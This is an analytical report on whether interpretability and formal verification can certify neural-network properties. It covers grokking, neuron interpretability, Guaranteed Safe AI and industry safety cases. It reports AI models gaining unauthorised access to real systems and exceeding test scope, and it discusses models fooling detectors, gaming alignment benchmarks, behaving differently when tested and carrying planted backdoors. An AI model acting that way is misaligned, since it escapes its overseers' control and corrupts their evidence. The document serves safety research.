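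The third sense is irreducibility in principle. Philosophers call a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts. A network's outputs can't be strongly emergent, because anyone with the weights and the input can calculate them by arithmetic. A weaker claim, that networks are computationally irreducible, is more plausible. It means that no calculation can predict a network's output in fewer steps than running the network. If this were true, a verifier could do no better than test the network on one input after another. For an agent, the verifier would also have to simulate its surroundings.

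Sudden improvements give the objection little support. They make it hard to forecast the next model from the last one, but a verifier can inspect the finished network. Emergence in Anderson's sense supports the objection better, because it suggests that working up from individual neurons to behaviour may be impractical. But this kind of emergence usually comes with a shorter description at some other level, which a verifier might be able to use. To rule out every kind of internal certificate, a critic would have to show something close to computational irreducibility.

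### The argument against circuits

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists don't trace single molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Applied to certification, their argument has three premises:

1. A large model's capabilities arise from a huge number of weak interactions between its parts.
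2. No short description in terms of circuits captures a capability of this kind, including what happens in unusual cases.
3. Checking a circuit can certify a capability only if the circuit captures it.

It follows that checking circuits can't certify these capabilities.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support the second premise with an argument about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so they think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

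Supporters of this objection also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these did less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model were probably involved too.

Krakauer and colleagues provide some support for the first premise by citing Anthropic's conclusion, from its attribution graphs, that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently needs an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". However, they do not share the view that language models are full of emergent properties, because they think learning and compression adequately explain most of what people call emergence in them.

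### Sudden scores

Three-digit addition is one of the best-known examples of a sudden improvement. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer has four digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁴, so scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to p of about 32%, 53% and 95%. On this assumption, the middle model already got more than half of the digits right, and its score of 8% hid most of the progress.

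Later work has not settled how many of the jumps this explains. Krakauer and colleagues report that a more continuous measure made the improvement smooth for some abilities, but that other studies question how general the result is. Another proposal is that larger models gradually get better at using examples in the prompt, which would raise their scores on many tasks at once. Krakauer and colleagues add that a jump can be real and still have an ordinary cause. For instance, a program may not work at all until its last piece is in place, but the finished program can still be explained in terms of its parts.

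### A sudden ability with a gradual mechanism

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an example of this. A one-layer transformer was trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but did badly on the rest. Thousands of training steps later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

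The researchers worked out how the trained network does the sum. It turns each number into an angle, in the way that an hour corresponds to a position on a clock face, and stores the sine and cosine of the angle. It then combines the two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb).

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which sets how fast the angle turns. The network uses several values of k at once. The score it gives to each possible answer c is roughly the sum, over those values, of

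cos(w(a + b − c)).

Every cosine equals 1 if c is correct, but the cosines differ and partly cancel if c is wrong. The study's main network used five values of k. If the cosines are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could track it during training. At regular points, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and measured how well it performed. They also tested whether the network could still answer the pairs it had trained on when only those frequencies were removed. For about the first 1,400 steps, the network mostly memorised. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric mechanism grew steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose sharply near the end, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

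So a sudden rise in a score does not mean that the ability has no mechanism, or that the mechanism appeared suddenly. The example also weakens the argument that an ability produced by many weak interactions can have no short description. Hundreds of neurons contribute to each answer, and a list of their separate effects would be long, but the computation can be described briefly in terms of rotations.

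This is a very small case, though. A verifier could test all 12,769 pairs in a moment, and mathematicians had known the formula for centuries. A task such as summarising a contract has no such formula. Even on the related task of combining permutations, many networks did not fit Wu and colleagues' explanation.

The larger examples are less clear. Krakauer and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's prediction error dropped suddenly as new internal structure for syntax appeared. They also discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Its activations contained a representation of the board, which looked like a compact model of the game. A later study concluded that this representation was closer to a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network uses it to choose moves is weak. A verifier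 would find a compact model of the board much more useful than a large collection of rules of thumb.

### Whether the parts are legible

In October 2026, researchers began a public dispute about how far people can interpret a network's individual neurons. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts together in arbitrary combinations. This is the main reason researchers train replacement networks before trying to interpret a model.

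Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and earlier helped develop this kind of research at OpenAI, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He now thinks the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping the data and size the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

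Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses to how it develops during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

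Cammarata says the percentages depend on judgements about how weak an activation to count and what to regard as a single job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) summarises the reactions to the essay that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Some researchers were enthusiastic, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to International Business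 Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

In reply, Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The outcome also matters to investors and other companies. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

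*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published in November, gives more systematic evidence from a newer Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Each time the model ran, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its main layers. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This is evidence against the premise that capabilities depend on a huge number of weak interactions, since the model predicts any one piece of text almost as well with only the strongest 8% of activations. However, a different 8% may be strong on the next piece, so a description that covers all text could still be very long.

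An average can also hide large effects on rare cases. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2 nats per token. A 2.9% rise could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the model gave the hundredth a probability more than 300 times lower than it normally would. A verifier concerned with rare failures would need to know which of these had happened.

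AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by disabling it. They could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

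These results make it more plausible that researchers could study a model directly, without a replacement network whose faithfulness they would have to prove, which would remove one source of error from a certificate. But the objection is mainly about how the parts interact, and labels for single neurons don't explain that. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, which can form more than a trillion pairs. Even if only 2% of the poles remain unexplained, that is about 65,000 poles. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% may also be less contradictory than they look, because someone can know what most neurons represent without understanding how they work together. Hilton's team ran into the same problem with a tiny network in AlgZoo.

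### How short a description has to be

Hendrycks and Hiscott want an explanation of roughly one paragraph because they have a human reader in mind. A certificate can be much longer, since a program can check it. It only has to be shorter than a list of every case, and no computer could store that list for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, while a terabyte is about 10^13 bits.

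This reply is inadequate as it stands, because the weights are already a complete description of the network and are far shorter than the list. The verifier needs a description from which a program can deduce the property with little computation. The argument about terabytes concerns only a description's size, so it does not show whether such a description exists.

Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott say much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule gets right, and that risks often arise in those cases. Suppose a short description covers 99% of inputs and the other 1% are exceptions that each need their own explanation. A proof that uses only the short description has to count the exceptions as possible failures, so it can't establish a failure rate below 1%. By the rule of three, 300 test runs without a failure would support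 the same bound with 95% confidence. Proving a failure rate of one in a billion would require a description that covers all but one input in a billion.

Krakauer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model has learned every detail of its training data separately and has formed no compact internal model. It would work more like looking up a number in a telephone directory than like doing column addition. The objection to circuits is strongest in this case, but by their definition nothing has emerged in such a model. If a capability is emergent in their sense, the network has a shorter description for researchers to find, although that description may not be a circuit. They say nobody yet has a theory of which tasks a model can master just by growing and which require it to reorganise internally.

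However, a verifier may not have to describe a whole capability. Even if nobody ever describes how an agent writes software, the part of the network that controls whether it sends a payment could be small enough to check. Checking that part would help only if no other part could do the same job, and other parts could do the job of the quotation-mark circuit that Somani studied.

The objection is therefore strongest against certifying a broad capability, such as programming or persuasion, by checking a few circuits in an ordinary trained model. It is much weaker when the property is narrow and depends on an identifiable part of the network. The objection would rule out internal certificates altogether only if large models were computationally irreducible, which nobody has shown.

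### Describing the network at a higher level

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they recommend representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit, instead of neurons or circuits. For example, researchers find a pattern associated with honesty, then measure, strengthen or suppress it. Hendrycks and Hiscott say this work has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, and has removed knowledge with dangerous uses. They also observe that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the whole matters more than any one component.

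Studies of simpler systems offer some support for working at a higher level. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), whom Krakauer and colleagues cite, studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to fixed rules about their neighbours. Some of these automata can carry out any computation, so no general shortcut predicts every detail of their behaviour. The researchers grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and found simpler rules that correctly predicted the large-scale behaviour, even for some of these automata. The large-scale behaviour of a process can therefore be predictable even when no shortcut predicts its details.

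A verifier would have to show that the details left out can't affect the property. This is easy to believe for a gas, because a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules and, if they move roughly independently, their random differences change the pressure by only about one part in 10^11. The same reasoning doesn't apply to neural networks. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems made of many nearly identical parts, such as gases, from systems that learn, where a process of adaptation adjusts each part separately. Training can arrange a network's weights so that one twelve-letter string changes everything the network does, and no comparable process arranges the molecules in a gas.

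Suppose Z stands for the higher-level quantities, such as the strength of an honesty pattern, and g(Z) is the behaviour they predict. A certificate would need a proof that

|actual behaviour − g(Z)| ≤ ε for every input in the set.

Work on representation engineering measures this difference on samples instead, which gives evidence about typical inputs, with the same limits as a probe. Proving the inequality would require bounding the effect of everything that Z leaves out, and the structureless noise that loosened the compact proofs would loosen this bound too.

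Anyone who moves to a higher level in this way gives up most of what a certificate adds to testing, unless they can also prove the bound. Hendrycks and Hiscott's own warning that compression loses unusual cases applies to patterns of activity as much as to circuits. They can accept this loss more easily than a verifier can, because they want to make models safer and do not promise a guarantee.

Higher-level descriptions could still shorten a proof. Two examples are the explanation of modular addition in terms of rotations and the averaging argument that made the cubic proof for Max-of-K possible. In both cases, the researchers could connect the higher-level description to the weights exactly or bound the difference.

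### Explanations that nobody can read

The other way to concede part of the objection is to accept that the explanation may be too long or too strange for people to understand, and to have a program use it instead. The Alignment Research Center takes this approach with its estimates from the weights. Much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case then no longer applies, because they assume that a person has to understand the result. But there may still be no structure for a program to use.

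Physicists are beginning to worry about a similar situation. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) quotes Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen who works on AI for physics. Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in the near future that physicists can't understand, and calls this a "dystopia of future science". This would be a serious loss for physics, which aims at understanding. But a verifier wants to know whether a network has a certain property, and could accept a proof that nobody has read if a trusted program has checked it. Mathematicians already accept such a proof of the four colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof has too many cases to work through by hand, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used the program Coq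 to check all of it.

Krenn hopes that other tools, perhaps AI systems, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim at Google DeepMind has tried to teach people what a network has learned. In one experiment, chess grandmasters solved puzzles built around ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas, though it was hard to judge how fully. Similar teaching might let a safety team learn something from an explanation too long to read, but the grandmasters were already among the best players in the world.

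A verifier who relies on an unreadable explanation can't use it to notice a problem that nobody thought to check for. A person who could follow the mechanism might see that a network gives correct medical advice partly by guessing what the patient wants to hear, but a program that checks only the claim "the advice is correct on these inputs" would confirm the claim and miss the guessing. When the explanation is unreadable, it therefore matters much more to choose the right property beforehand and state it exactly.

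## Which properties could be certified

A certificate establishes only the property that someone wrote down, which may not be the one people care about. Suppose a verifier proves that a payment agent never sends more than £1,000 in one transfer. The proof still holds if the agent empties an account with a hundred transfers of £1,000, because the property doesn't limit the total.

A property's definition must specify which inputs it covers and what counts as a failure. If the failure happens outside the network, the definition also needs a model of how the network's outputs affect the world. The table ranks five properties by how precisely they can be stated, starting with the most precise.

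| Property | Inputs to specify | What counts as failure | Model of the environment | What existing methods can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a finite task | Every possible input, such as all lists of four numbers | A wrong answer | None | Prove it for toy networks |
| Stability under small input changes | Everything within a stated distance of chosen examples | A different answer | None | Prove it for small networks; give loose bounds for single layers of language models |
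| How rarely a given detector fires | A probability distribution over inputs | The detector returns 1 | None, if the detector reads only outputs | Sample common events; estimate rare ones in random networks |
| "Does not deceive" | Every conversation the network might have | No agreed definition | What listeners know and will conclude | Raise alarms, but not certify |
| "Causes no harm in the world" | Every situation the network might meet | No agreed definition | Everything its actions could affect | Nothing in general |

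### Properties of the outputs alone

Accuracy is easy to specify for Max-of-K because a line of ordinary code can find the largest number. But anyone who can write a fast, correct program for a task has little need for a network that does it. Accuracy proofs would be most useful for tasks where answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as solving a sudoku.

A verifier can check stability without being given the correct answer, because it compares the network's answers with each other. This guarantees less than a proof of correctness, since a network that labels every photograph a stop sign is stable. The stated distance also may not match what people mean by a small change. Tilting a photograph by two degrees barely changes how it looks, but may change many of its pixels by far more than the proof allows.

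A detector replaces a vague event with the output of a program. In the scheme that the Alignment Research Center describes, language models would investigate each output and label it catastrophic or not. The true risk then satisfies

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(detector fires) + P(catastrophe that the detector misses).

An estimate from the weights would cover only the first term. If the first term were one in a billion and the second one in 10,000, the overall bound would still be about one in 10,000. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. Training the model not to trigger the detector could therefore lower the first term by teaching the model to fool the detector, which would raise the second.

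### Deception and harm

Some properties are hard to state even for one kind of output. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about some cases. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to identify its beliefs.

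The same problem arises with lying. Roughly, a network lies on input x if, for some statement s,

it asserts s on x, and it believes on x that s is false.

The first half concerns the network's output, but the second concerns the computation behind it, which is a good reason to look at internals. A verifier could replace "believes" with a probe's score, and might then be able to prove that the network never asserts anything the probe marks as disbelieved. That proof would establish honesty only to the extent that the probe measured belief. A network could also satisfy the proven property and still mislead people with selectively chosen true statements.

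Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy like this can match what people mean in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. A rough definition may therefore be good enough for a simple classifier but not for a system that can plan around it. Learning the definition from human judgements doesn't fully solve the problem, because even unlimited data usually fits several definitions.

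A narrower property can avoid some of these difficulties. cheema discusses "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A developer could state a version of this, without having to define honesty, as a limit on how much the model's behaviour may change when someone adds or removes signs of a test. A model that behaved badly with or without those signs would satisfy the property, but ordinary tests could reveal the bad behaviour. However, the developer would have to list the signs in advance, and the model might notice others.

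Harm can also be easier to define for a whole system than for one of its parts. Engineers can specify, in terms of positions and speeds, that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show one. To check this, they also need a model of the road and the people on it.

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show why the accuracy of that kind of model matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Even a logically valid proof, based on the test's design, that Claude could reach only simulated machines would have reached a false conclusion.

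In UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5, by contrast, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. To certify that this couldn't happen, someone would have had to define the scope precisely enough for a program to distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

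### Finding a harmful mechanism and ruling one out

An investigator needs only one example to show that a harmful mechanism exists. They must identify a part of the network, find an input on which it causes harm, and show that the harm stops when they disable that part. Other people can repeat the experiment without understanding the rest of the network. Showing that no harmful mechanism exists is much harder, because the investigator has to account for the whole network.

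Anthropic encountered a similar asymmetry when it searched transcripts, rather than internals, for incidents like the four above. An AI agent first went through about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic identified three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

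Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works. If a search catches a fraction d of incidents, its chance of catching four out of four is d⁴, which is 5% when d is about 0.47. At 95% confidence, the result shows only that the search catches at least about 47% of incidents like these. All four came from tests built by the same company, so other kinds of incident could be harder to spot.

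Someone may also have deliberately hidden a mechanism. Cryptographers have proved that a person who controls the training of certain kinds of network can plant a behaviour that nobody can feasibly find, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that some mathematical problems used in modern cryptography have no efficient solution. Dalrymple and colleagues cite such undetectable backdoors as an extreme case in which testing fails.

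### Two forecasts from 2025

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that researchers could learn to diagnose problems inside even very advanced models. The goal is something like a brain scan, with a high chance of revealing many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He thinks a model's outward behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether it is deceptive. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again.

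Amodei bet strongly that this would be possible within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He based his optimism partly on the more than 30 million features researchers had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. He also cited an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

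In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he no longer thinks interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He thinks people rightly distrust a model's outward behaviour but don't apply the same standard to interpretability, whose tools have errors of their own. It is also hard to prove that a model has no deception circuit, because investigators who don't find one may have missed it.

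Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that either interpretability or output testing can reach that level for systems far smarter than people, and recommends combining many imperfect methods. He is less confident about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

A reader replied that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain deception, so they wouldn't need to show that the remainder was harmless. Others objected that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts it addressed, and that a description could carry unwanted behaviour in details nobody had interpreted. Goodfire's simulated neurons, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage in 2026, may be an improvement, but the measures aren't directly comparable.

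Amodei's 5 to 10 years have not passed, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Natural language autoencoders helped AI agents find the root cause of behaviour that a model had learned to hide, which supports his view. But they didn't help the agents find more of the individual quirks, and detecting "most" problems would require finding many of them. Measuring progress towards that goal also requires knowing how many problems there are, which is possible only when researchers have planted them. People discovered the known break-ins by observing what the models did or by searching transcripts.

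Nanda's doubts about guarantees still look right. UK AISI wrote in December 2026 that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Nanda also considered reading the chain of thought an easier place to start than interpretability, though a reader warned him that future models might reason in ways people couldn't observe. Reading the chain of thought has since become less dependable, which makes internal methods more necessary but doesn't make them more reliable.

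The two forecasts are more compatible than they sound. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and a scan detects 90% of such problems without raising false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance of a problem falls from 10% to

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%.

That would be valuable and would meet Amodei's goal of detecting most problems, but a developer who wanted 99.9% confidence would need much more. In a later interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and didn't expect anything else to do so either. But he told 80,000 Hours that people could be "pretty confident" that a system wasn't sabotaging them if they got the early stages right.

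### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose designing AI systems so that they come with a quantitative guarantee. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, in their sense a program that produces the evidence, shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

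They grade each part by how much safety it would provide. For specifications, level 3 is a set of hand-written rules for a few limited properties, while level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. For verifiers, level 1 is improvised testing and level 9 is a proven upper bound on the chance of failure. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read, but they consider level 9 sufficient when the proof is formal, because a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof.

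The verifier can check each output before anything acts on it, so nobody has to understand the neural network. For example, a language model might translate a program from C into Rust, and the verifier would try to prove that the two programs behave alike and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. Checking the translation is much easier than certifying the model that wrote it, and if the check fails, the model only has to try again. But someone must be able to specify what counts as a good output, and there must be time to check it. Dalrymple and colleagues see a smaller role for interpretability, which might help turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that a program can verify.

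The main objection is that nobody can model the physical world well enough. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any such proof concerns a simplified model, and that applying it to the world also requires detailed data about the starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no proof that it would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the proposal replaces the original problem with that of showing that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

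Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved the system safe for n steps according to the model. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% after a thousand steps but only 37% after a million. At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days.

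*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right when a precise forecast would be wrong. Such a model must allow for everything that could happen, but may also allow for things that couldn't. Engineers can add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler, safer controller when they differ. The proof then only has to show that the simpler controller could still recover, for a short period at a time. A commenter on Dickson's article adds that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday conditions.

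This reply is convincing for machines that engineers can limit in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A monitor for unexpected internet traffic might also have caught the faulty world model in Anthropic's tests. The reply is weaker for systems that talk to people. If the world model allows for every possible reaction, almost any message might lead someone to do harm, so the verifier can approve almost nothing. A model that allows for fewer reactions may leave out the one that happens. Compact proofs have a similar problem, because cautious allowances for everything unexplained can make a bound useless.

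Defenders also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so an outside reviewer can object to a particular assumption.

### What a present-day safety case rests on

Developers of leading models currently rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a detailed one for misalignment in high-stakes settings and rates the risk "low". Anthropic's previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

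The argument rests on eight main claims. Some concern what the models could do without anyone noticing, and others concern whether safeguards such as monitors, sandboxes and reviews of code changes would prevent serious harm. The claim closest to a certificate is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment of them.

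None of the eight claims is a theorem about a model's weights. Internal evidence fits best in the alignment assessment, where researchers can use it to check whether a model's good behaviour in a test depends on recognising the test. Anthropic's later audits of Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools for this. Anthropic had already listed among the August report's limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

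Internal evidence can add a lot to such an argument, even if it proves nothing by itself. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a model is misaligned, and each of the four kinds of evidence is four times as likely if the model isn't misaligned. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 2,560. But if they all depend on tests that the model can recognise, together they may be worth little more than one, leaving the odds near 1 to 40. Internal evidence is most valuable if it fails for different reasons than the tests do, which is also why Nanda wants to include it.

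METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They therefore assessed Anthropic's account of the evidence and did not inspect the models' internals themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

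Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews, and Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

With better access alone, a reviewer still wouldn't know what to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned to game them during training. In 2025, Amodei argued against making brain scans of AI models a legal requirement because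 he thought it wasn't clear what such a law should require companies to do.
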